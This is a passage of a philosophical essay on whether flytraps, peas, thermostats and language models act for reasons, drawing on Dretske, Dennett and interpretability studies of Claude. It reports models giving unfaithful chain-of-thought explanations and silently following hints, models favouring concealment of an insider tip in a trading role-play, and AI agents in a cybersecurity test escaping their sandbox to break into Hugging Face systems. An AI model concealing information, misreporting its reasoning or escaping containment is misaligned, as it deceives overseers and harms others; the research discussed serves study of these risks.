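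The stored charge resembles the build-up towards a threshold that Schurger and colleagues proposed to explain when people move. But willing must involve more than such a build-up, or a flytrap would be halfway to willing after one touch. When Joan was about to bid for the clock, the thought of her gas bill stopped her. No such thought can affect the charge in the trap, which can only grow or fade. Monti's patient is convincing for a similar reason, since his brain activity depended on what the question meant.

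### Causes, stimuli and motives

Schopenhauer thought that every change in nature has a cause that makes it necessary, but that causes work in different ways. A cause in his narrow sense acts on lifeless things, and its effect is proportional to it. The harder one billiard ball strikes another, the faster the other rolls, and the striking ball loses as much motion as it passes on. A stimulus acts on plants, and on processes such as digestion that animals are unaware of. Its effect need not be proportional, since a little more warmth may make a plant grow faster and a little more again may kill it. A motive acts on animals and humans through perception, so a glimpse of meat is enough to move a dog. Schopenhauer added that humans can also be moved by things that are distant or still to come, because they can think about them.

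The flytrap fits his description of a stimulus well. The insect's feet supply hardly any of the energy that shuts the trap, and the trap can close without an insect. Bergstrom and Helfrich (2026), in *Thermal petiole wounding triggers trap closure in Dionaea muscipula*, got traps to close by touching the leaf stalk with a hot soldering iron. The effect of a motive, by contrast, depends on what the animal takes the thing to be, so a dog that took the meat for a stone would leave it alone.

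Schopenhauer thought a motive was as much a cause as a push is, and differed from it by working through cognition. He was right that plants and people do not differ in whether their behaviour has causes. But acting on something perceived is not enough for acting for a reason, since a rat that presses a lever out of habit perceives the lever too.

He also thought that everything in nature is will in its inner being, so that a plant, and even a stone, is will without knowledge. He is using "will" for far more than an agent's setting itself to do something. Even on his theory, a flytrap that has been touched once has no motive.

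### Peas that seem to gamble and to learn

Other researchers have made stronger claims for plants. Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh (2016), in *Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity*, grew peas with their roots divided between two pots. Both pots had the same average level of nutrients, but the level stayed steady in one and varied in the other. According to The Scientist's *Evidence of risk assessment in plants reported*, the researchers weighed the roots in each pot after three months. The peas grew more roots in the variable pot when the average level was low, and more in the steady pot when it was high.

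A sensible gambler would do the same. Someone who needs ten pounds for the bus may as well bet if they have only five, but should keep their money if they have twenty. Oxford University headlined its announcement *Not so pea-brained after all! Pea plants demonstrate ability to 'gamble'*.

But Dener and colleagues warn that the way nitrogen affects growth may explain some of the result. Suppose that roots do not grow below 3 units of nitrogen, grow faster as the level rises, and reach full speed at 20. If the average is 2, roots in a steady pot never grow, while roots in a pot that alternates between 0 and 4 grow half the time. If the average is 20, roots in the steady pot always grow at full speed, while roots in a pot that alternates between 10 and 30 slow down half the time. Each root responds only to the nitrogen around it, yet the plant looks prudent. We could test whether a gambler was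 betting for her bus fare by offering her a lift and seeing whether she stopped, but the pea experiment included no comparable test.

In *Learning by Association in Plants*, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016) went further and claimed that peas can learn to associate one thing with another, as Pavlov's dogs did. They grew seedlings in the dark inside Y-shaped tubes, with fans and blue lights at the tops of the arms. Three times a day for three days, a fan blew for an hour, then the fan and a light ran together for half an hour, then the light shone alone for half an hour. For some seedlings the wind and the light came from the same arm, and for others they came from opposite arms. On the fourth day the lights stayed off, and the fan was placed where, going by the training, it signalled light in the arm that had not been lit last. About two thirds of the seedlings grew towards that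 arm. Seedlings tested without a fan all grew towards the arm that had been lit last.

Since the wind meant opposite things to the two groups, the peas cannot just have been growing towards it or away from it. But Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, considers whether the wind disturbed their growth towards the light. About half would then have ended up in the other arm by chance, so they would still have differed from the seedlings without a fan.

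Markel repeated the experiment with 203 seedlings in the main conditions, compared with 73 in the original, and had them scored by an observer who did not know how each had been treated. The fan made no significant difference. But Markel's seedlings did not reliably follow the last light even without a fan. This makes the failure to replicate less decisive, because a learned response would be hard to detect among plants growing almost at random. It also casts doubt on the original claim, which relied on peas always growing towards the last light. Markel used a different variety of pea because the original was unavailable.

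Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, called Markel's protocol unsuitable. Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, answered that the differences between the set-ups could not explain the failure. A later review, *Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes*, still presents the original result as showing that peas learn by association, which seems premature. *Debunking a myth* points out that plants had appeared to learn by association in some earlier experiments, mostly from the 1960s, but that nobody had replicated those results either.

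This dispute is part of a larger one about whether plants are conscious. The Spanish philosopher Paco Calvo argues that plants behave flexibly and pursue goals, and he takes seriously the possibility that they are conscious. The American botanist Lincoln Taiz and his colleagues reply that plants neither have consciousness nor need it. But acting for reasons may not depend on consciousness. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that an agent could act even for moral reasons without being conscious. Learning by association would not be enough for acting for reasons either, since even the pigeon that kept losing its food by pecking had learned that way. Calvo would have a much stronger case if a pea plant gave up a learned response when its outcome lost its value.

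### Who wired the thermostat

Dretske thought that learning matters, but only because of what it does to the states inside an animal. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, explains Dretske's account using a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The heater came on just now because the room got cold, which Dretske called the triggering cause. The structuring cause is that somebody wired the thermostat so that cold turns on the heater and not the washing machine. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske draws the same distinction with a computer. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, but the hardware and the program explain why it does.

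The distinction leaves reasons something to explain even if biologists can account for every bodily movement. Nerve signals trigger the movement of a rat's paw, but on Dretske's view the rat's beliefs explain why those signals cause pressing.

To reach this conclusion, Dretske had to explain how something inside a body or a machine can mean anything. An inner state indicates a fact if, under normal conditions, the state occurs only when the fact holds. Many thermostats contain a metal strip that bends as the room cools, so its bending indicates cold. Beliefs can be false, but a state cannot indicate something that is not so, so believing requires more than indicating. A state represents a fact once it has the function of indicating that fact. It acquires this function when it comes to control some behaviour because of what it indicates. It can then fail to perform the function properly, as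 a smoke alarm does when toast sets it off.

The strip in the thermostat has such a job, but an electrician gave it that job. She connected it to the heater because she knew it bent in the cold and she wanted the house to be warm. The meaning of the bending helps to explain the thermostat's behaviour only through her reasons.

The flytrap's wiring evolved. Two signals close together usually mean that something is moving in the trap, and plants that closed in response presumably caught more food and left more offspring. This explains why flytraps with this wiring exist. But a particular flytrap has it because it grew from a seed with certain genes, and would have it even if no insect had ever come near.

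A trained rat's wiring comes from its own past. A state in its brain indicated that the lever was there, and because pressing at those times brought food, that state came to cause pressing. So what the state indicates explains why this particular rat behaves as it does, without appeal to an electrician's reasons. Dretske explained desire in a similar way. The rat's wanting pellets consists in a tendency for such links to form when its behaviour brings pellets.

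### Instincts, habits and learning machines

Dretske's account explains why a flytrap and a thermostat have no reasons of their own, but it seems too strict about instinct. A deer may fear wolves from birth and have learned which path leads out of the valley. What it has learned could give it a reason to take that path, but on this account its inborn fear could not give it a reason to run. Ludwig goes further and imagines a person who has existed for only five minutes. If she opened a window and said that she wanted fresh air, we would accept this as her reason, although she has no history of learning. Dretske might deny that she has reasons yet, and Ludwig's argument does not depend on this example.

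His other objections are more serious. A belief that someone has insulted me may make me shout, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. If a state gets its meaning by coming to cause one kind of behaviour, it is hard to see how that meaning could explain the other kinds.

The experiments on spoiled food make this problem worse. When a rat stops pressing because it no longer likes the pellets, its knowledge of what pressing produces leads it to press less, although it learned this while pressing more. Dretske's description fits a rat that keeps pressing out of habit much better, because the pellets have linked seeing the lever to pressing it. But that rat shows no sign of pressing to get the pellet. In its simple form, the account explains habits best and has trouble with the behaviour that gives us most reason to credit a rat with a purpose.

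Ludwig also objects that, on Dretske's account, an inner state gets its meaning too late for that meaning to explain the behaviour. The state has a meaning only once it has its job, and by then it already causes the behaviour. A woman may become an interpreter because she speaks Portuguese, but not because she is an interpreter. Likewise, the rat came to press because the state in its brain *indicated* the lever, not because it *meant* the lever. A defender could say that the meaning at least points us to the fact that explains the behaviour, but Ludwig asks why we shouldn't then just mention that fact. Dretske had wanted to show something stronger, that what our beliefs mean affects what we do.

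The account may also attribute beliefs to machines too readily. Suppose a thermostat has a dozen sensors and no fixed wiring. It turns on the heating at various times, and whenever someone in the house turns it off, the links between the heating and the sensors that were active weaken. After a month, it heats the kitchen whenever the hall light goes on, because the light has usually meant that someone was coming home. In 1985 Dretske thought that even the most sophisticated computers lacked something that rational agents need. Yet the account he published three years later seems to give this thermostat a belief, since the light sensor came to control the heating through the device's own history and because of what the sensor indicated.

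One objection is that the thermostat has only a habit. If someone left the kitchen window open, so that heating the room did no good, it would go on heating until somebody turned it off, because it has no record of what the heating achieves. A weaker objection is that a designer chose what would count as success for the thermostat. Evolution settled what counts as success for a rat, which did not choose to like sugar either.

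### If treating it as a believer works

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett would consider the thermostat's behaviour and set aside its wiring and its past. He held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it will do by assuming that it has them and acts sensibly on them. He called this taking the "intentional stance" towards it. Even with an ordinary thermostat, we can assume that it wants the room at 68 degrees and believes the room is colder, and so predict that it will turn on the heater.

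*Folk-Psychological Explanations* argues that treating a thermostat this way is instructive but also partly mistaken. It objects more strongly to treating a vending machine this way, because the machine does not do whatever it "thinks" will bring it a nickel. If one way of getting coins fails, it never tries another. Similarly, a thermostat whose heater has broken will not close the windows. We can predict what the thermostat will do just from the temperature at which its strip completes the circuit, even if someone holds a match to the strip. But the nephew might use poison, a pillow or a forged will to get the house, and no single physical fact about him would let us predict all of these.

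Dennett could accept this, because he thought that a thermostat's beliefs differ from ours only in degree. His view makes it easier to discuss machines that are more complex than a thermostat but not much like us. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) draws on Dennett to argue that the answer depends on whether we have good explanatory reasons to view an AI system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives. But the intentional stance is less helpful when we want to know *which* reason someone acted on. We could predict that the nephew would poison the tea by assuming either that he pitied Charles or that he wanted the house.

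*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) criticises an attempt to turn a test of this kind into a measurement. The measure scores how far something is directed at a goal by how well we can predict its choices if we assume it is doing its best to achieve that goal. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese in a maze scores higher than one that wanders at random. But if there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good, so the measure cannot distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one just wandering about. Even when a mouse heads for the cheese, its path does not show whether it wants that piece, any piece, or just something to eat.

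Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively seems too pessimistic. We could swap the cheese for another piece, or feed the mouse first, and see what it does. Some questions about its goal would remain open, but that is also true of people. Someone who goes to the kitchen for cheese may never have considered whether buffalo cheese would do.

### Whether an organism's purposes are real

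Biologists often take something like the intentional stance towards plants. *Venus flytraps' metabolome analysis discloses the metabolic fate of prey animal foodstock* describes a plant that "estimates" the size of its prey from the electrical signals. People disagree about whether to take such language literally.

Desmond and Huneman, in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, count a system as an agent if it has a purpose, does all it can to achieve that purpose as its surroundings change, and is itself a cause of what it does. They exclude a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, because it is not a cause of its own rolling. A flytrap that adjusts its enzymes to the struggles of its prey seems to qualify.

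Some biologists treat agency as shorthand for natural selection. When they say that stags lock antlers to get mates, they mean roughly that stags which did not compete left fewer offspring. Others think that organisms' purposes are as real as a bear's claws. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, explain agency through hierarchical structure and control. Desmond and Huneman defend a view they trace to Kant, that biology cannot do without the idea that organisms are agents. On this view, organisms do not have agency in the way that they have mass, but rational beings like us cannot help seeing it in them.

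If Desmond and Huneman are right, the flytrap's seeming like an agent is little evidence about whether it has reasons, because it would seem like one either way. Even if its purposes are real, they need not be reasons, since this definition of agency is meant to leave out any thinking that may go on inside the organism. But we don't have to put the flytrap in the same class as the swollen door just because it has no reasons. Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that philosophers who start from intentional human action find it hard to say anything positive about simpler kinds of agency. Unlike the door's sticking, the flytrap's closing serves its own needs.

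### Reasons why a robot moves

Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, applies Dretske's two kinds of cause to robots. A robot's programming provides the structuring causes of its behaviour, and its surroundings provide the triggering causes. Both are explanatory reasons, just as oversleeping can be the reason why someone missed a lecture. Sandis asks whether a robot can also have motivating reasons, which would require it to act in light of something it takes to favour its action.

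The same question arises for anything that learns. Ludwig says it is not clear that Dretske's account explains what an agent saw in favour of her action as well as what caused it. A month of corrections explains why the thermostat turns on the kitchen heating when the hall light goes on, and so why the kitchen gets warm. This does not by itself show that the thermostat takes anyone's coming home to count in favour of warming the kitchen, and the thermostat cannot report whether it does.

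## A language model that explains how it added two numbers

A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Unlike a thermostat, it can answer when someone asks why it did something, and its answer usually sounds sensible. But the answer may still be false, as the split-brain patient's explanation for pointing to a shovel was. To check it, researchers have to compare it with what happened inside the model. This is easier than with a patient because they can record a model's activations, change some of them, and run the model again from exactly the same starting point.

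### How a model produces text

A model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a score for every token that could come next, then turns the scores into probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

where the sum runs over all the tokens and *T*, the "temperature", is a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. Suppose there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the first has a probability of 88 per cent, and at a temperature of 0.5 it has 98 per cent. The program then either takes the token with the highest score or draws one at random according to the probabilities, which programmers call sampling. It adds this token to the text and starts again with the longer text.

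Developers train a language model to predict the next token in huge amounts of human writing, then usually train it further by rewarding some of its answers. They don't program it with a rule for adding numbers, so if it can add, it has developed its own method, which researchers have to discover.

### Two routes to 95

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's older models, added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Two paths through the network worked in parallel. One estimated the sum, while the other worked out its last digit. The last digit must be 5, because 6 and 9 make 15. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, only 95 fits both.

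When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school, carrying the 1. They suggest that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without them. If so, it acquired the two skills separately, and nothing in its training made them match. This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them.

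The researchers warn that their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact. So they may have missed something that resembles carrying. But other work also suggests that models do not add as schoolchildren do. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and they propose that the models add by a "Clock" method. A dial with ten hours shows roughly how this could work. If the hand starts at 6 and moves forward 9 hours, it stops at 5, which is the last digit of 6 + 9, without any carrying.

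Claude's answer was wrong about its method, but that does not show that Claude was wrong about a reason. A shopkeeper who tells a customer that two items come to £95 may have no idea how she added the prices. If he asks why she said 95, she can still answer that this is what they cost together. The nerve signals in her brain are not her reasons for saying it, and the two paths through Claude are likewise not its reasons for writing "95". If Claude had a reason at all, it was presumably that someone had asked for the sum and the sum was 95. The example shows that a model can describe its own workings fluently and wrongly, but not whether a model acts for reasons. It may not be a case of confabulation, because people who confabulate believe what they are saying, and nobody has shown that Claude did.

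### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude described its method after it had answered, so the description could not have affected the answer. Many current models first write out some reasoning, known as a chain of thought, and then compute their answer from text that includes it. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an early test on Claude models, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, reworded it or inserted mistakes. If a model gives the same answer despite an inserted mistake, either it noticed the mistake or its answer did not depend on that step.

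Another test changes the question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a typical version with three small and medium-sized models. A model first answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then ask it again, adding a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is an option, right or wrong, that the model did not choose. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. *Thought Branches* (2025) cites earlier work by Turpin and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues that found hints change models' answers even when the written reasoning never mentions them.

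These silent switches differ a little from the shoppers' choice of stockings, because a professor's opinion is quite a good reason to believe something. A model that switches to B and then argues for it from the facts of the question may be leaving out the best reason it had. That makes it more like the nephew, if he poisoned Charles for the house but talked only about his pain.

An explanation can be true without being complete. Someone who rechecks a sum because a friend looked doubtful, and finds a mistake, can truthfully say that she changed her answer because of the mistake. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* similarly argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint the model was given. Whether this defence works depends on what the hint did. *Thought Branches* points out that a hint might lead a model into an argument it would otherwise have recognised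 as bad, or might slightly bias each sentence. Its method is to restart the model many times from different points in its reasoning to see where the answers begin to shift.

Anthropic's researchers found clear examples of both faithful and unfaithful reasoning in the same model. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its activations included the step it had written down, the square root of 64. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation they found no trace of. When they added a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the suggested number to find steps that would lead to it.

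More recent models may explain themselves more faithfully. *Lie to Me* cites a study which found that three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than models without this training. But the study used only hints that invite a model to agree with somebody, and newer systems have since surpassed all three. Other work it surveys suggests that faithfulness also depends on the task and the form of the reasoning. People also explained some kinds of choice far better than others.

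### A secret number that nobody had chosen

Newer models still explain choices after the fact. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, a list of ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten.

Unlike a person who has secretly chosen a number, these models did not have one in mind before they were asked. The text so far determines a model's scores, and that text was the same in every run until the model answered. Nothing inside a model could therefore have made 3 its secret choice in one run and 8 in another. The difference arose only when the program sampled the answer. Once a model had named an option, it also explained why it had chosen it, much as people did when shown a photograph that the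 experimenter had swapped for the one they chose.

By contrast, when Shkolnikov put a choice into the text at the start, as in "Your secret choice for this game is index 8," the models gave that option about 99.9 per cent of the probability. If he also supplied a reason, they later reported it, so a model can report a reason that is already in its text. To find out whether it can report anything about itself that is *not* in the text, researchers have to change the model and leave the text alone.

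### Changing what a model represents

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a prompt contradicts what a model has learned. They told two older open models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, something like "According to the Encyclopedia, the capital of France is New York" and then asked for the capital of France. They treated the models' internal representations of Paris and New York as competing beliefs.

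To measure these, they copied activations from one run into another, replacing the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then mentioned Paris, for example, they counted Paris as present at that point. They took the share of points at which the true answer was present and subtracted the share for the false one. In Gemma, the median difference was 0.45 when the text contained no false claim. It fell to 0.34 when the text mentioned the false answer in passing, and to −0.35 when the text asserted that the false answer was correct. The difference was −0.22 when the claim came from an anonymous Reddit post and −0.40 when it came from an encyclopedia. Llama's results shifted in the same directions, but the true answer was still present at more points than the false one. Like the chimpanzees who saw food or heard a rattle, the models responded more to the better evidence.

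The researchers then strengthened the belief that the model had *not* acted on. While the model was reasoning, they added activations that encoded that belief. The scores of the two answers moved in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the task, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A shift counted as a success even if the answer stayed the same, for example when the model still strongly favoured Paris but slightly less than before.

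It is also doubtful that the researchers were changing a belief. A representation of New York is not a belief that New York is the capital of France. Strengthening the representation may only have made the words "New York" more likely, just as memorising "ocean-moon" made students more likely to say "Tide".

One of Anthropic's experiments is harder to explain in this way. When researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is, its activations first represented that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". If the replacement had only made a word more likely, we would expect the answer "California". Instead, Claude combined the altered step with what it had learned about California's capital.

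The researchers also changed what Claude was working towards. They gave it the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before Claude began the second line, its activations represented "rabbit", and it ended the line with that word. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", Claude wrote a sensible line that ended in "green". Heyes and Dickinson wanted experimenters to change an animal's belief and its desire separately, and these experiments come fairly close to that with a model. But we should be careful about calling the planned word a desire, because Claude wrote towards "green" just as readily even though it ruined the rhyme.

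Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also tested whether models can report such internal states. They gave a model 30 questions, each labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant one of the beliefs had been, and asked it to label new questions without telling it what the numbers meant. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Gemma labelled 42 to 48 per cent of factual questions correctly and Llama 46 to 54 per cent, though Llama did hardly better than chance on a harder task about what pronouns refer to. The researchers then inserted activations for the false answer without changing the question. Gemma labelled that answer's dominance "high" in 47 per cent of factual questions, up from 17 per cent. Since the wording was the same, the labels must have depended partly on the model's internal state. The researchers call this preliminary evidence. It suggests that a model can have some access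 to its own states and still be quite wrong about how it adds.

The word "reason" can even apply to a single artificial neuron. In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) calculated how strongly each neuron in a network that reads handwritten digits "speaks for" the picture showing a particular digit, such as a 3. They showed the network pictures of a digit and reversed the twenty neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against that digit. For every digit except 1, the network's answer changed every time. But these neurons are reasons in the way that black clouds are a reason to expect rain. The clouds are a reason even if nobody sees them, so finding such reasons in a network does not show that it acts in the light of them.

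### Whether a full causal explanation excludes reasons

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that reasons guide what a language model writes. He describes its operation as "fully characterized by probabilistic input-output mappings learned from data". But a complete causal explanation does not by itself exclude reasons, since if it did, people would not have any either. Neuroscientists might one day explain every movement of the woman at the shed by what happens in her nerves and muscles, and she would still be pulling because she wanted her coat. Davidson thought that an action could have both kinds of explanation.

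List argues that we can describe a human being as a physical system in which neurons fire, but that we also need to describe people as agents to explain why they vote as they do or turn up for work. Similarly, describing a model's algorithm does not make a description in terms of beliefs and goals false. Keshet could accept this, because he allows that a physical system might realise genuine thought and that free will does not require breaks in the chain of causes. He therefore has to show that something is missing from this particular mechanism.

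He is right that sampling is not choosing. If a woman tosses a coin to decide between two restaurants, the result does not reflect a preference for either. Shkolnikov used an outside randomiser to select between true and false answers. It returned the false one about 53 per cent of the time, although the models favoured the true one in most cases. But sampling matters little when a model gives one token 99.9 per cent of the probability, and not at all when the program always takes the highest-scoring token. The random fluctuations in Schurger's account of human movement likewise matter less when someone has a reason for her choice. We need to know why one token got a higher score than another.

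Keshet answers that training teaches a model which words tend to follow which, not what they mean or whether they are true. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, replies that this sort of argument confuses what a system was trained to do with how it came to do it. An accurate picture of the world can help a model predict text, as philosophers List cites have also argued. Natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring, but the woman is not pulling at the door for the sake of her offspring. Keshet's description of training is also incomplete. He says that sampling plays no part in it, but when developers reward a model's own answers, they usually sample those answers first.

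He also compares a model with a thermometer. A reading of 22°C is about the temperature only for people who can read it, and if it is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. This is a good account of thermometers, but nothing inside a thermometer uses the reading, while Claude's representation of Texas led it to Austin. Keshet can still deny that "Texas" means anything *to* Claude. He points out that a model trained only on text learns words only through their relations to other words, and that models which also process images often make little use of the images. A person who has never been to Texas also knows it mostly through words, though she can connect those words with heat, roads and cattle that she has seen.

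Keshet's best argument is that models lack commitment. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises, then justify breaking them in another conversation, and he thinks it cannot reconcile the two or treat either as its own position. Someone whose opinion changes with each questioner hardly has an opinion. But Keshet is mainly asking whether models can be morally responsible, which he thinks requires an agent to see its actions as its own. A rat cannot do this either, yet it can press a lever to get a pellet. So even if his argument shows that models are not responsible for what they write, it does not show that they fail the modest reading of acting for a reason, which requires only that beliefs and wants guide what an agent does.

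List thinks that many AI systems plausibly meet something like this modest standard. He defines beliefs as representations of how things are and desires as representations of a state to bring about. If we can explain a system well only by crediting it with beliefs and desires, that is evidence that it has them, just as the success of explanations that use gravity is evidence that gravity exists. He leaves open whether any current system has free will, which in his view also requires alternatives to choose from and control over one's actions. An agent has control if its mental state makes the difference to what it does, meaning that it would not have acted without that state and would still have acted with it in other similar circumstances.

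By List's test, the representation of Texas made a difference to Claude's answer. But the test relies on the same counterfactual questions that we could not use to identify the nephew's reason when either motive would have been enough, or to distinguish Davidson's frightened climber from one who let go on purpose. The test is good for finding which states matter, but it does not show that the system acted for the sake of what they represent.

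### Beliefs and desires kept in a file

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask what different theories of belief and desire imply about "language agents", which are programs that repeatedly call a language model and store their observations, plans and goals as English sentences in files. In a simulated town called Smallville, one of these agents started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked them what activities they wanted, and used their answers in its plans.

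| What a theory takes belief and desire to be | Whether language agents have them |
|---|---|
| Dispositions to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if one's beliefs were true | Yes |
| Whatever makes sense of behaviour as rational | Yes |
| Dispositions that include conscious experiences | At best borderline cases of belief, if the agents are not conscious |
| Internal representations with a content, which cause behaviour roughly as common sense expects | Yes |
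| States with the roles that scientific psychology finds in humans | Perhaps not |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that, according to a wide range of theories, language agents have beliefs and desires. This is least surprising on the first theory, which they think may also imply that quite simple learning programs have beliefs. The second is the approach of Dennett and the later Davidson. The rat and the language agent are very different cases on Davidson's version, because the rat has no language, while the agent's abilities are almost entirely linguistic.

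The fourth theory is the most interesting because it concerns what happens inside the agent. The sentence about the party has a meaning and helps cause the invitations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that these agents' language of thought is English. Keshet could object that an English sentence gets its meaning from the people who use English, just as a thermometer's reading gets its meaning from the people who use the thermometer. A sentence about wanting a party can also affect behaviour without being a desire. An actor who reads in the script that his character is desperate to give a party will hurry to invite people, even if he would rather go home.

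### Whose objective it is

If an agent really wants something, it should stop pursuing it by means that no longer work. Shkolnikov tested this with a method similar to spoiling a rat's food. His two models, Gemma and Qwen, played Alpha, an automated trader that had traded on a secret tip about a merger. He compared how strongly they favoured admitting or concealing that Alpha had received the tip. When concealment protected Alpha's profits, telling the models that their objective was to maximise returns increased their preference for concealment, by 12 percentage points in Gemma and 9 in Qwen under one wording of the question. If they were pursuing profit, the same objective should have increased their preference for admitting the tip when concealment would lose the profits. It still increased their preference for concealment, by 3 points in Gemma and 4 in Qwen.

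The models look rather like the rats that kept pressing after long training. Perhaps the talk of returns made them answer as a shady trader in a story would, regardless of the effect on Alpha's profits. But a rat may also keep pressing because it has not yet tasted the spoiled food again. Something similar may have happened here, since Shkolnikov's checks suggest that the models did not reliably represent which answer would cost Alpha money. He therefore treats this result as exploratory.

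Whether concealment could mislead anyone did affect the models' answers. When Alpha's manager did not already know about the tip, Gemma favoured concealment by an average of 33 points more, and Qwen by 13. The effect depended heavily on the question's wording, ranging from 1 point to 59.

Shkolnikov borrows Davidson's distinction between a reason that merely fits an action and the reason for which someone acted. An objective can likewise fit a model's behaviour without driving it, and an experiment can show whether it does. But Shkolnikov defines agency as behaviour driven by the system's own objective, and he supplied the profit objective in the prompt. Even if a better experiment showed that this objective drives the models' answers, it would not show agency in his sense. He compares the model to a person who reads out a misleading script. The listener may form a false belief, but the scriptwriter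 devised the strategy.

He applies the same reasoning to the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the company's systems. Their behaviour was long, adaptive and directed at a goal. But the goal came from the test, and the surrounding program kept prompting the models to continue.

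Removing the instruction is a reasonable first test of whose objective it is. If the interest in profit disappears along with the sentence about returns, we have little reason to attribute it to the model, though we might still attribute it to a larger system. The Smallville agent consists of a model and its files, so a goal in one of those files could belong to the agent even if it doesn't belong to the model. List similarly says that free will would belong to the whole AI system, not to the computer that runs it.

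Shkolnikov also counts training as an outside source of objectives, and this makes his standard too strict. A rat's liking for sugar comes from evolution, and many people get their ambitions from their parents. He allows that biological objectives can organise a flytrap's behaviour, even though evolution supplied them. An objective can evidently belong to a system that did not originate it. It seems more important whether the objective persists when instructions change, and whether the system will give up other things for it.

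An objective that changes with every instruction may serve a more lasting one. A saleswoman drops her monthly target when her manager sets a new one, but she is working to keep her job throughout. Perhaps training gives a model a lasting aim of this kind, such as doing what the prompt asks. But a model without any such aim might also follow instructions, simply because training made text that follows them more likely. Showing that a model does what it is told is therefore not enough to tell the two apart. The patients who imagined playing tennis also took their aim from someone else's instruction, and their case was persuasive because of how their brains carried it out.

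## A language model told to think of fruit while copying a sentence

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave a language model an instruction rather like the one the patients in the scanner received. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", and recorded its activations. Claude wrote out the sentence without mentioning fruit. But Claude produces "crookedly" in three pieces, "cr", "ook" and "edly", and when it had reached "ook", the top word in a readout of its activations was "orange", sometimes with "lemon" close behind.

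The researchers then replaced the fruit with a calculation, 3² − 2. At the same point in the same word, the readout moved from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then "seven". In a third task, they asked Claude to count the characters in each line of a passage without writing the number down. After a line of 40 characters, the readout contained "forty", along with nearby numbers such as 39 and 41.

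This looks like willing without any observable change in behaviour. To tell whether it is, we need to know what the readout measures and what makes "orange" appear in it. A hidden change alone is not enough, because a flytrap also changes inside after one touch while its leaves stay open.

### How the readout works

A language model computes its activations in layers, each working on the results of the one before. Only the last layer's activations translate directly into scores for the next token. Those in the middle are long lists of numbers without labels. Gurnee and colleagues label them by their effects. Slightly changing a middle layer's activations also changes the last layer's, which makes some words a little more likely, either immediately or later in the text. If changes in a certain direction tend to make "orange" more likely across many texts, the researchers take that direction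 to represent "orange".

To do this for every word at once, they calculate for each layer

*J* = average of ∂*f* / ∂*h*,

where *h* is the activations at that layer, *f* is the activations at the last layer, and ∂*f* / ∂*h* is how much *f* changes when *h* changes slightly. The average covers a thousand passages of text, and includes effects on later tokens as well as the current one. To read a particular set of activations, the researchers compute

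scores = *W* × norm(*J h*),

where norm rescales the numbers to a standard size and *W* is the table the model itself uses to turn its last activations into scores for tokens. The highest-scoring words make up the readout.

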